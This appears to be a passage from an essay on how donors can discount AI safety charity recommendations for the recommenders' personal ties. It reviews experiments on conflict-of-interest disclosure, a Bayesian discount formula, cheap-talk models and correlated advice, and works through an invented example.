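Only Mowshowitz offered evidence of an effect on the decisions, and the influence he described was too diffuse for a recusal rule to cover. The OpenAI case involved the closest personal tie, but it was a single grant with several other plausible reasons behind it, so nobody can tell whether a different director would have made the same decision.

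The Long-Term Future Fund came closest to having usable data. Each row of its 2019 spreadsheet listed the managers' votes, the amounts they suggested and the conflicts they had flagged. Someone with access could work out which grants had depended on a flagged vote, but not whether those grants were good.

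## Does disclosure help readers judge advice?

A recommender who discloses a tie relies on readers to adjust for it. In laboratory experiments, people usually adjust too little, and advisers who disclose a conflict of interest often give worse advice than advisers who have one but don't disclose it. Disclosure works better when it leads advisers to avoid the conflict. These experiments used coins, dice and house prices, not charities, so applying their results to donation advice takes some guesswork.

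### The coin-jar experiment

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports the best-known test, and Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the full figures. In the experiment, 147 Carnegie Mellon University students took part, 67 as advisers and 80 as estimators. Estimators saw six jars of coins, each for about ten seconds from three feet away, and guessed their values. The jars held between $10.01 and $27.06. Advisers could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. They wrote down a suggested value, which went to an anonymous estimator.

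Estimators could earn up to $5 for an accurate guess. Some advisers earned money in the same way, so they had no reason to mislead anyone. The others earned more the further the guess was above the true value, up to $5.50. For some of these advisers, a bold note under the suggestion told the estimator that the adviser's pay depended on how high the guess was. For the rest, there was no note.

| Average per jar | No conflict | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
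|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers with an undisclosed conflict suggested values $3.32 above what they privately believed, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested values $7.10 above. Estimators who saw the disclosure discounted the advice, but not by enough. Suggestions were $4.00 higher with disclosure and guesses were $1.33 higher, so estimators removed about two-thirds of the increase. With disclosure, estimators earned 34 cents less per round and advisers earned 36 cents more.

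Chance could explain some of these differences. The increases in the suggestions and in the estimators' errors are statistically significant, but the increase in the guesses isn't, and both changes in earnings narrowly miss the usual threshold for significance.

People also tended to undervalue the jars. The average jar held $18.16, about $2.50 more than the advisers without a conflict thought. Inflated advice therefore often moved estimators closer to the truth by accident, which helps explain why an undisclosed conflict cost them only 5 cents. To correct for this, Cain recalculated the earnings as if each jar had been worth what those advisers believed. Estimators would have earned $2.42 with no conflict, $1.89 with an undisclosed one and $1.42 with a disclosed one. By this measure, disclosure lowered earnings by 47 cents, almost as much as the 53 cents lost to the conflict itself.

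In the last three rounds, the experimenters announced the true value of each jar after the guesses. This didn't help the estimators, who earned slightly less in those rounds, although three rounds gave them little time to learn.

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports a later experiment that used four houses in Pittsburgh instead of the jars. People valued the houses more accurately than the jars. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000, those with an undisclosed conflict $236,000, and those with a disclosed conflict $255,000.

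Sah repeated this experiment in 2019, and an online atlas of replications lists it as a successful replication of Cain and colleagues. Advisers again exaggerated more when they had to disclose. As in the original, there was little or no sign that disclosure changed the estimators' guesses or made them less accurate, though the two experiments combined suggest that it cost the estimators money. There is therefore stronger evidence that disclosure makes advice worse than that it harms the people who receive the advice.

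### Why advisers exaggerate more

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore proposed two explanations for why advisers might exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest. In moral licensing, advisers feel freer to exaggerate because they have warned the other person. In strategic exaggeration, advisers inflate their advice because they expect the other person to discount it.

*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes tests of licensing and strategic exaggeration. In the first, people considered it less unethical for an adviser to mislead someone if the adviser had disclosed the conflict, which fits licensing. In the second, many advisers who changed their advice because of disclosure exaggerated more, but a smaller group exaggerated less because they expected the other person to dismiss obviously inflated advice.

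Other researchers haven't always found these effects. In the experiment behind *Disclosing advisor's interests neither helps nor hurts*, advisers didn't find deception more acceptable after disclosure, and they deceived people equally often with and without it. The wider theory of moral licensing, that good behaviour makes people feel entitled to behave badly afterwards, is also in doubt. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, a 2025 analysis pooling many experiments, found signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published, so the average effect is probably smaller than it looks. Licensing is a plausible risk for recommenders, but it doesn't justify assuming that everyone who discloses a tie is exaggerating.

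### Why readers discount too little

People find it hard to ignore a number they have seen, even if they know it is unreliable. Cain's dissertation describes an experiment in which 112 students answered questions such as how many people lived in the United States. The true figure was 281 million, but students first saw a suggestion of either 422 million or 141 million. The experimenters warned some of them that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The warnings had no significant effect, and answers still moved towards whichever number the students had seen. A donor who reads that a group is "the best in the field" may have similar trouble ignoring that claim after learning that the author used to work there.

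People may also notice a disclosure without thinking it applies to their own adviser. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) reports a trial of just over 1,900 patients at the Cleveland Clinic, a US hospital group. Before an appointment, some patients received a letter about their doctor's financial relationships with industry, worth $20,000 or more. The letter made patients more aware of these relationships but had no significant effect on their trust in the doctor. Only 6% of those who remembered the letter said it had changed their opinion.

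Disclosure can also fail to influence expert readers. For *The impact of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, John and colleagues (2019) ran a randomised trial with 885 reviewers at a medical journal. Only some reviewers saw the authors' conflict of interest statements before judging a manuscript. According to Maderer's (2019) summary for Carnegie Mellon University, the statements didn't affect the reviewers' recommendations or ratings of the research.

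A recent survey seems to contradict these results. In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) described economics papers to economists and members of the US public, then disclosed a conflict and asked how it changed their trust. Trust fell by 28% on average. The results may differ because the survey drew attention to the conflict by asking about it directly, whereas a patient or reviewer has many other things to think about.

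Even these attentive readers adjusted their trust only slightly for the size of a payment. A consulting fee of $10,000 reduced trust by 37%, and a fee of $1 million reduced it by 44%. Barrios and colleagues think this suggests that people worry more about unconscious bias than about authors selling their conclusions. Economists were also more forgiving of conflicts in their own specialty than in others. If donors who work in AI safety are similar, they may be too relaxed about ties that an outsider would question.

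### When disclosure makes advice harder to refuse

Disclosure can reduce trust in advice and still make people more likely to follow it. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain tested this in *The Burden of Disclosure* by having people choose between two dice that offered different prizes. One die's prizes were worth more than twice as much on average as the other's, but some advisers won a prize only if the person they advised chose the worse die. When these advisers recommended the worse die without disclosing their interest, 52% of people followed the advice. When the advisers disclosed their interest, 81% did, although people said they trusted the advice less.

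Sah gives two reasons. People don't want to deprive the adviser of a reward they now know about, and they don't want to imply that the adviser is biased. The second reason also applies to conflicts that don't involve money, where Sah and colleagues found the same pattern.

An experiment on a ferry to Connecticut showed a similar effect outside the laboratory. A man asked more than 250 passengers to complete a survey in exchange for their choice of $5 or a lottery ticket worth less than $5 on average. When he made no recommendation, 8% took the ticket, and when he recommended it, 20% did. When he added that he would get a bonus if they took it, 42% did.

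The pressure depends heavily on whether the adviser is present. In further versions of the dice experiment, compliance fell from 84% to 52% when a third party made the disclosure, and from 88% to 50% when people could change their minds after the adviser had left. Donors who read a list at home should therefore feel much less pressure than the passengers did.

A written disclosure can mislead readers by making the writer seem more expert. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, showed young adults a real blogger's post about a website for finding apartments. Some versions included a prominent statement that the website had paid the blogger. Readers of those versions rated the blogger as more expert and were more likely to say they would take the advice. Fewer than half of them remembered the disclosure. The effect shrank when the researchers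 asked people to write down their thoughts about the disclosure.

Patients are more likely to choose surgery when their surgeon admits a bias towards it. In a study of more than 250 consultations about prostate cancer, 71% of patients whose surgeon admitted this bias chose surgery, compared with 26% of the others. However, the surgeons may have differed in other ways. When researchers randomly assigned about 450 men to watch a video with or without the admission, the gap was much smaller, at 74% against 65%.

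### Where disclosure improves advice

Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, tested what happens when advisers can refuse a conflict of interest, which the coin-jar advisers couldn't do. Each adviser knew how many dots were filled in on a large grid and advised someone who had to guess the number but could see only a small corner of the grid. In the first experiment, every adviser earned more if the other person guessed too high. In the second, advisers could choose between that arrangement and a smaller payment for an accurate guess.

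| | No disclosure | Mandatory disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| **Conflict unavoidable** | | |
| Average exaggeration in the advice | 29 dots | 92 dots |
| People who guessed within 10 dots | 27% | 13% |
| **Conflict avoidable** | | |
| Advisers who accepted the conflict | 63% | 33% |
| Average exaggeration in the advice | 62 dots | 8 dots |
| People who guessed within 10 dots | 14% | 35% |

Disclosure made the advice worse when advisers could not refuse the conflict, as it had with the coins. When they could refuse it, disclosure led many of them to do so, and most who refused gave an ethical reason. The people they advised earned $1.73 on average with disclosure and $0.71 without it.

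In a third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, disclosure improved the average advice by reducing the number of advisers who accepted a conflict of interest. Without disclosure, 39% accepted one, compared with 16% when disclosure was compulsory and 24% when it was voluntary. Disclosure didn't make the advisers who accepted a conflict more honest, since they exaggerated by about 140 dots under all three rules.

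Voluntary disclosure worked nearly as well as compulsory disclosure partly because the experimenters told people when an adviser had chosen not to disclose. In ordinary life, people often don't notice when information is withheld. Sah and Loewenstein mention research on films that studios release without first showing them to critics. These films earn more than films with bad reviews because some filmgoers don't realise what the missing reviews imply.

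It is less clear whether public disclosure discourages the strongest ties. Sah and Loewenstein argue that it should, because a luxury holiday from a drug company looks much worse than a free pen. But *Keeping a Clean Reputation* cites a study of US states that publish drug companies' payments to doctors. Payments fell for doctors who received less than $100 and rose for those who received more.

Reputation, sanctions and professional norms can also help disclosure reduce bias. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) review experiments in which disclosure reduced bias. Koch and Schmidt found this effect when advisers could build a reputation and the people they advised got feedback, and Church and Kuang found it when people could punish bad advice. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, Sah (2019) found that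 disclosure reduced bias where advisers thought clients should come first, but increased it where self-interest was the norm.

Cain and Banker object that these experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to spot. Some advisers gave values they knew were impossible, and the people they advised often found out. But a doctor who prescribes a sponsor's drug can sincerely believe it is the best one, and no one can easily prove otherwise. This is a strong objection, though Cain was also defending his own earlier work. Cain and Banker make that history plain in the article, but they declare no conflicts of interest in its formal statement.

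*Keeping a Clean Reputation* gives another reason for caution. In its version of the coin-jar experiment, having clients rate their advisers reduced bias only when the conflict was undisclosed.

Recent reviews are mostly sceptical and draw largely on these older experiments. The University of St Andrews' *Conflicts of Interest* (2025) lists licensing, strategic exaggeration and misplaced trust among the unintended effects of disclosure. *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* (2026) says the usual case for transparency is weak. Graham and colleagues (2025), who reviewed research on conflicts of interest in biomedicine, call for more evaluation of policies other than disclosure.

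### Would donation advice be different?

Everything in this part is inference, because none of these experiments involved recommendations about where to donate.

Some features of AI safety giving should make disclosure work better than it did in the laboratory. Few recommenders receive money from the groups they praise, and most care whether those groups succeed, so they have less reason to mislead donors deliberately. They also publish under the same name for years, and readers can question them in public. A reader who knows that a recommender used to share a house with a group's director can point out the missing disclosure, which can protect readers who didn't know about the tie. *Insinuation Anxiety* counts this kind of oversight among the benefits of disclosure.

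Players in the coin-jar experiment learned what the jars contained, but donors seldom find out how much good a group did. Recommenders therefore have the same deniability that Cain and Banker describe in doctors, which makes public criticism much less useful for correcting bad judgment.

The effect of norms is also hard to predict here. A "clients first" norm would mean giving donors an accurate ranking, but many recommenders probably see themselves as serving the cause. Someone who believes that a friend's group reduces the risk of catastrophe may feel that recommending it a little more enthusiastically helps everyone, including the donor. Reminding this person of their duty to donors might not make the advice more accurate.

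Pressure to follow the advice should be weak for a donor who reads a blog alone, but stronger when the donor and the author know each other. Lightcone Commons may most closely resemble the ferry experiment, because a funder who rejects an evaluator's advice also reduces that evaluator's fee, and both of them know it.

The expertise effect is harder to assess. In the invented list, readers can take "I worked at Fernhill for two years" as both a warning about the author's loyalty and evidence that the author knows the group well. The blog readers were probably wrong to treat a sponsorship as a sign of expertise, but Fernhill's former employee does know more than an outsider. Some readers will therefore give the ranking more weight after reading the disclosure, and they may be right. Others may reject good advice merely because it came with a warning. Sah and Feiler (2020) studied this risk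 in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*.

Disclosure is most likely to help with ties that recommenders can still avoid. Someone who knows they will have to disclose a board seat or AI shares may decide not to accept the seat or buy the shares. Sah notes that this works best if people know about the duty to disclose when they accept the tie, so a published rule would help more than asking recommenders about their ties a year later. Recommenders can't undo an old job or a long friendship, and can avoid the conflict only by stepping aside.

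The experiments also suggest some easy improvements. Recommenders could state their ties before their praise, and write "no ties" where that is true, so that readers notice when a disclosure is missing. A platform could add these disclosures itself, which would remove some of the pressure that a personal disclosure puts on readers.

A second opinion may help more than any of these. But Loewenstein and colleagues found that people gave biased advice less weight only when they saw it at the same time as unbiased advice, both were accurately labeled, and the biased advice was clearly biased. The Fernhill disclosure meets most of these conditions, because readers learn that the author ranked the group first and that a reviewer with no ties ranked it third. But they can't tell from this whether the author's ranking is biased, since two honest people could easily disagree by two places.

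## How can a reader discount a recommendation for the recommender's ties?

A reader who learns that a recommender has ties to a grantee can apply a discount, which means lowering their estimate of the grantee. A short formula gives the size of the discount from how much the recommender knows and how much favouritism the reader expects. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI safety recommenders, so every input below is illustrative, and donors should replace them with their own guesses.

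### A formula for scores

Suppose a recommender gives each group a score, made up as follows:

score = true quality + bias + error

Bias is the amount the tie adds to the score. Error covers all other mistakes and is as likely to make the score too low as too high. On the quality scale, the average group is at 0 and one unit is one standard deviation, a common measure of spread. If quality follows a bell curve, a group at 1 is better than about 84% of groups and a group at 2 is better than about 98%.

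The reader's best estimate is then:

estimated quality = (score − expected bias) × Vq / (Vq + Ve + Vb)

Each V is a variance, the square of a standard deviation. Vq describes how much groups differ in quality, Ve how large the recommender's errors tend to be, and Vb how unsure the reader is about the bias. Subtracting the expected bias removes the favouritism the reader expects. The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality. If it is one half, the reader should believe only half of the advantage that a high score seems to show, because high scores are often partly due to errors in a group's favour.

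In the table, Vq is 1 and every recommender gives the group a score of 2.

| Recommender | Ve | Expected bias | Vb | Calculation | Estimated quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tie | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 × 1/2 | 1.00 |
| Friend with a modest bias | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 1.4 × 1/1.5 | 0.93 |
| Friend with a large, uncertain bias | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 × 1/2.25 | 0.44 |

Both friends know the group well, so their errors are typically half the size of an outsider's. For the friend with a modest bias, this knowledge nearly makes up for the favouritism, so the reader ends up with almost the same estimate as from a stranger. The other friend's knowledge falls far short of making up for the favouritism.

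The formula without the bias terms is an old idea in charity evaluation. GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) illustrates it with BeerAdvocate, a website that ranked beers as if each had ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66 stars. A beer with a single five-star review would score about 3.8, while one with a hundred would score about 4.9. In the same way, a glowing review of a charity moves the formula's estimate away from the average, and a more reliable review moves it further.

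### Why unknown bias costs more than known bias

If bathroom scales always read exactly two kilos too heavy, an owner who knows this can subtract two kilos and get the right weight. Subtracting two kilos is much less helpful if that is only the average error and the actual error varies each time.

The same is true of recommenders. Suppose the reader knew that a friend always adds exactly 1 to the score. Vb would be 0, and a score of 2 would give an estimate of 1 × 1/1.25 = 0.80. The friend in the last row of the table also adds 1 on average, but the estimate is only 0.44 because the reader isn't sure of the amount.

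Uncertainty about the bias also affects how much the reader learns. The reader's uncertainty about a group starts with a variance of 1. It falls to 0.50 after a recommendation from a stranger with no ties, to 0.33 after one from the friend with a modest bias, and to 0.20 after one from the friend whose bias is known exactly. It falls only to 0.56 after one from the friend with the large, uncertain bias, who is therefore less informative than the stranger. With these inputs, a friend is more informative than a stranger as long as Vb is below 0.75. The size of the expected bias doesn't affect this comparison, because the reader can subtract it.

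Medical statisticians treat flawed studies in a similar way. In *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009) explain that a bias of known size would only shift a study's result, whereas a bias of unknown size also widens the range of plausible answers. They reanalysed eight studies of a treatment for pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood, using expert opinion about each study's biases. The adjustment made the treatment look about 10% more effective but almost tripled the variance of the estimate.

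This is a practical reason for recommenders to describe their ties precisely. If a recommender says only "I have connections to some of these groups," Vb stays large for every group on the list. A more specific statement, such as "I worked there for two years and left in 2024," narrows the range of bias the reader has to consider, though it doesn't make the recommender any less fond of the group.

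### Choosing the numbers

*A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* (Villner and Bottai, 2025) describes several ways to estimate a bias, including using outside data and expert judgment. In one series of medical analyses, researchers corrected their results because separate studies had found that the median observational study overstated the treatment effect by 30%. Donors have no comparable estimate for recommenders' ties. Studies of grant review have measured the effects of ties, but the committees and fields they covered are too different from AI safety giving to provide one.

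A donor therefore has to estimate the bias by judgment, which a technique from Turner and colleagues can make less arbitrary. They compared each study with an imaginary version free of its flaws. A donor can likewise imagine the same review by someone who knows just as much about the group but has no tie to it, and estimate how much lower that person's score would be. That difference is the expected bias. The donor then picks a range that seems about two-thirds likely to contain the true difference. A range of 0.1 to 1.1 gives the modest bias in the table, with an expected value of 0.6 and a Vb of 0.25. A range of 0 to 2 gives the large, uncertain bias.

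It helps to write these numbers down before reading the praise, since readers tend to discount too little once they have seen it. It also helps to try more than one set. If the same group ranks first with both the small and the large discount, the donor doesn't have to decide which discount is right.

The method has some weaknesses that better guesses about bias wouldn't fix. The arithmetic is simple, and Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) notes that Luke Muehlhauser, then at Open Philanthropy, had called this kind of adjustment straightforward. But the donor also has to decide which groups to include in the average. GiveWell saw this difficulty with a deworming charity, which one could compare with other deworming charities, all health charities or all charities. A list of recommended groups usually leaves out the weakest candidates, so its average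 may be well above the field's.

The bell curve may also be wrong. In the comments on GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, Carl Shulman objected that a bell curve makes outstanding charities practically impossible, even though smallpox vaccination did vastly more good than typical giving. Holden Karnofsky, who had proposed the model, agreed that one shouldn't apply a bell curve directly to the number of lives saved. He suggested applying it to the logarithm, so that each added unit multiplies the good done by the same factor. Toby Ord replied that even this version allows too few extreme successes and leaves no room for charities that do harm. Both problems matter in AI safety, where donors hope for rare successes and some groups might make matters worse. The formula is therefore more reliable for comparing two ordinary groups than for judging a claim that one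 group is a hundred times better than the rest.

Extravagant praise can also make a reader less sure of the recommender. Karnofsky considered rough estimates whose typical error is as large as the estimate itself. With an average of 0 and Vq of 1, such an estimate of 1 is worth 0.5 after adjustment, an estimate of 2 is worth 0.4 and an estimate of 4 is worth only 0.24. If a friend's praise seems less informed the stronger it gets, "good" may be a stronger recommendation than "the best group in the world".

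### When the recommender only says yes or no

Many recommenders don't give scores, but either endorse a charity or decline to. Suppose one charity in four is good, and a donor could see a verdict on each of 400 charities. A recommender with no ties to the charities endorses 60% of the good ones and 20% of the others, while a friend of all the charities endorses 90% of the good ones and 60% of the others.

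| | Good charities | Other charities | Chance that a charity in this row is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| All charities | 100 | 300 | 25% |
| Untied recommender endorses | 60 | 60 | 50% |
| Untied recommender declines | 40 | 240 | 14% |
| Friend endorses | 90 | 180 | 33% |
| Friend declines | 10 | 120 | 8% |

The friend endorses more of the good charities than the stranger does, but also endorses so many of the others that the friend's yes is weak evidence. It raises the chance that a charity is good from 25% to 33%, whereas a stranger's yes raises it to 50%. A friend's no is stronger evidence than a stranger's, because the friend so rarely turns down a good charity.

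Myers (1998) made a similar argument about foreign policy in *When biased advice is a good thing*, building on a model Calvert published in 1985. When an adviser who usually favours a policy opposes it, a leader learns about dangers that a neutral adviser's objection wouldn't reveal so clearly.

The same reasoning applies in reverse to rivals. Suppose a rival endorses 40% of good charities and only 10% of the others. The rival's endorsement would raise the chance that a charity is good from 25% to 57%, more than the untied recommender's would. If the rival didn't endorse the charity, the chance would fall only to 18%.

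This can mislead donors when they apply it to published lists, because a group missing from a list wasn't necessarily rejected. A recommender who knows that criticism of friends sounds credible can also include harmless criticism, such as saying that the staff work too hard. A criticism is more convincing if it would make a donor give less.

### Why a broad ranking can tell you more than an exact score

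The formula treats bias as a fixed amount, but a recommender who expects readers to subtract something can add more to compensate. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what a reader can learn from such an adviser, using what is now usually called the Crawford–Sobel model. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, fixed mistakes in one of the paper's proofs, but the theorem itself was correct.

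In a simple version of the model, a group's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the friend knows it exactly. The donor wants to estimate it correctly. The friend wants the donor's estimate to be 0.1 too high, and both know this.

Exact scores don't work here. If the quality is 0.5 and the donor believes whatever the friend says, the friend will say 0.6. A donor who sees through this will subtract 0.1, so the friend will say 0.7. However much the donor subtracts, the friend has a reason to add more, so the donor can't infer the quality from the score.

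Now suppose the friend can only say "weak" or "strong", and the donor takes "weak" to mean a quality below 0.3 and "strong" to mean anything above it. The donor's best estimate is the middle of each range, so "weak" leads to an estimate of 0.15 and "strong" to 0.65. If the true quality is 0.2, the friend would like to exaggerate slightly and have the donor believe 0.3. But "strong" would overshoot this by 0.35, while "weak" falls short by only 0.15, so the friend truthfully says "weak". If the true quality is 0.5, the friend wants the donor to believe 0.6 and truthfully says "strong".

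The closer the friend's interests are to the donor's, the more grades are believable. The table follows from formulas in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026), which restates the model before extending it.

| How much too high the friend wants the estimate to be | Largest number of believable grades | Where the grades divide |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.36 and 0.64 |
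| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 or more | 1, which tells the donor nothing | – |

With a gap of 0.10, even two grades reduce the donor's average squared error by 63% compared with no advice. But the top grade always covers the widest range. "Strong" covers everything from 0.3 to 1, so a donor who hears it from a friend learns little about whether the group is merely decent or exceptional. The donor learns more from a friend's low grade because it covers a narrower range, much like a friend's refusal in the yes-or-no example.

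Unlike the adviser in the model, real recommenders don't know a group's exact quality, and most of them probably don't calculate what readers will believe. They also publish repeatedly and may want to protect their reputations. Even in the model, advice may be useless, because another possible outcome is always that the adviser talks at random and nobody listens. In the discount formula, uncertainty about bias always reduces the information a reader gets, but Jain and Roy cite earlier research in which a reader can do better when an adviser's bias stays hidden.

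Still, the model gives a sensible rule for reading lists by people with ties. Donors should mostly ignore the difference between scores of 8.8 and 9.2, and pay more attention to whether the recommender put a group in the top or bottom half.

A ranking is more reliable when the recommender has the same tie to every group being compared, because discounting each group equally leaves the order unchanged. If a recommender once worked at two groups, those jobs matter mainly when a donor compares either group with a third.

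### Several recommenders with the same tie

If five people who recommend a group are all friends of it, averaging their opinions won't cancel out most of their bias, because their biases mostly point the same way. If each person scores the group about 1 point too high, the average will also be about 1 point too high. Averaging does reduce other errors, because one person's overestimate can offset another's underestimate.

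If the recommenders' bias comes entirely from a shared source, averaging n recommenders' scores divides Ve by n in the formula but does not change the expected bias or Vb. The next table uses the earlier inputs and assumes that every recommender gives the group a 2.

| Number of recommenders | Estimated quality if none has a tie | Estimated quality if all are friends with the same large, uncertain bias |
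|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 0.49 |
| Unlimited | 2.00 | 0.50 |

No number of friends can push the estimate above 0.50 here. Welton, Ades and colleagues (2009), in *Models for potentially biased evidence in meta-analysis using empirically based priors*, likewise derived limits on what medical researchers can learn from trials at high risk of bias. The limit is less strict when friends have separate reasons for their favouritism, such as a shared home for one and an old grant for another, because some of the uncertainty then averages out, though the expected bias does not.

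Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of sources with related errors is worth a smaller number of independent ones, and often a remarkably small number. A common formula for that number is:

independent opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

The correlation ranges from 0, if the recommenders' mistakes are unrelated, to 1, if they always make the same mistakes. For the friends in the table it is 0.8, so five of their opinions carry about as much information as 1.2 independent ones.

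One untied recommender would therefore help far more than another friend. To combine different kinds of opinion, a reader can subtract any expected bias from each one and weight the result by 1 / (Ve + Vb). The average quality of 0 is weighted by 1 / Vq, which is 1 here. A single friend with the large, uncertain bias has a weight of 0.8 and an adjusted score of 1. If an untied recommender also says 2, the estimate becomes (0.8 × 1 + 1 × 2) / (0.8 + 1 + 1) = 1.00. Adding the untied recommender raises the estimate from 0.44 to 1.00, while adding four more friends would raise it only to 0.49.

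Recommendations can also draw on the same source even when the recommenders have no friends in common. Mowshowitz's 2025 list grew out of work for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so a donor who finds the same group on the list and in the fund's table may be seeing some of the same judgments twice.

Asking several AI models doesn't solve the problem either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of short texts relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models made so many of the same mistakes that all nine were worth only about two independent votes. When they all agreed on one set of questions, they were right only 91% of the time, although independent judges of the same ability would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Newer models have since overtaken those tested, which included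 GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but better models won't necessarily be more independent, because the number of independent votes stayed close to two even on tasks where the panel was right 93% of the time. Models asked about an AI safety group may also draw on the same recommendations the donor has read.

There is one theoretical reason not to seek more advice. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025) found in *The Choice of Political Advisors* that a leader may sometimes do better to drop a like-minded adviser, because a better-informed but more biased adviser will then be more truthful. This could matter to a large funder whose advisers know about each other. Someone reading a public list doesn't have to worry about it, because the list's author doesn't know what else they will read.

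### A procedure for one recommendation

A donor can turn all this into five steps:

1. **List the ties.** For each one, note the dates, any money involved and which way it is likely to push. Then write down a small and a large discount.
2. **Separate checkable facts from judgments.** A friend can't make a published paper appear or disappear, so a fact the donor has confirmed needs no discount. But friends choose which facts to mention, so look up the same facts about the alternatives.
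3. **Look for criticism of friends and praise of rivals.** Give both extra weight, unless the criticism is too mild to put anyone off.
4. **Find one untied opinion.** Check that person's ties too, and whether they formed the opinion separately.
5. **Decide whether the discount changes the choice.** If the same group wins with no discount, a small one and a large one, there is no need to refine the numbers.

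Recommendations often mix facts with judgments in the same paragraph. *My 2025 donations so far* explains a $100,000 gift to Lightcone mainly by the donor's respect for Oliver Habryka's thinking and judgment, and adds that the Survival and Flourishing Fund matched the gift. A reader could ask the fund to confirm the match. The donor's opinion of Habryka may be well founded, but a reader has to take it on trust.

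The author who used to work at Fernhill Research might have written this invented entry at the top of the list of ten groups:

> I rate Fernhill Research 9 out of 10. Fernhill published four papers last year on a budget of $600,000. It finishes what it starts, and its director has the best judgment of anyone I've worked with. I wouldn't give it money to expand, because its last two hires were mistakes.

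In second place is the Marlow Institute, also invented, with 8 out of 10. The author has no tie to it. The list explains that 5 means an average group and that every two points above it represent one standard deviation, so Fernhill's score is 2 on the scale used above and Marlow's is 1.5. (Few real lists have such a helpful key, and donors usually have to guess what a score means.)

The donor with $5,000 starts with the disclosure. The author's two years at Fernhill, presumably under the director, and regular lunches with its staff are all likely to raise the score. The donor tries both of the earlier sets of inputs for friends, which give expected biases of 1.2 and 2 points out of 10.

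Fernhill's website lists the four papers, and its tax return confirms the budget. The donor also compares the projects Fernhill announced in 2023 with what it has published since, and finds that it finished four out of five. These facts are encouraging, but Marlow has published five papers on a similar budget, so they don't put Fernhill ahead. The main remaining argument for ranking Fernhill first is its director's judgment, and the donor has only the author's word for that.

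The donor believes the remark about the last two hires because it is real criticism that would put off someone donating to help Fernhill grow. Marlow's second place is also informative, because Marlow competes with Fernhill for researchers and donations. If loyalty to Fernhill affected Marlow's score, it probably made the score too low. The donor doesn't adjust the score but remembers this possible bias in case the result is close.

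For an opinion from someone without ties, the donor could look for an independent review such as *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, though it concentrates on AI policy and the donor would have to check its author's ties too. The list already includes scores from a reviewer with no ties to Fernhill, who gave Fernhill 7 and Marlow 8. The reviewer gave another group 7.5, but the list's author gave it only 6, so it finishes well behind on the combined scores. The list's author chose the reviewer, which makes the second opinion a little less independent.

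On the quality scale, the reviewer scores Fernhill 1 and Marlow 1.5. The donor combines these scores with the author's, using the weights from the previous part. For Marlow, the donor treats both the reviewer and the author as ordinary outsiders (Ve = 1).

| Treatment of the author's tie | Fernhill | Marlow |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for inside knowledge, no discount for bias | (4 × 2 + 1 × 1) / 6 = 1.50 | (1.5 + 1.5) / 3 = 1.00 |
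| Modest bias | (2 × 1.4 + 1 × 1) / 4 = 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Large, uncertain bias | (0.8 × 1 + 1 × 1) / 2.8 = 0.64 | 1.00 |

Fernhill wins easily if the donor ignores the tie, but loses narrowly after a discount for the modest bias and clearly after a discount for the large one. If the uncertainty stays at the modest bias's level, the two groups come out equal when the expected bias is 0.5, or one point out of ten. The donor therefore only needs to decide whether the two years at Fernhill and the lunches added more than a point to its score. This donor thinks they probably did, and that Marlow's score may be a little low, so the $5,000 goes to Marlow.
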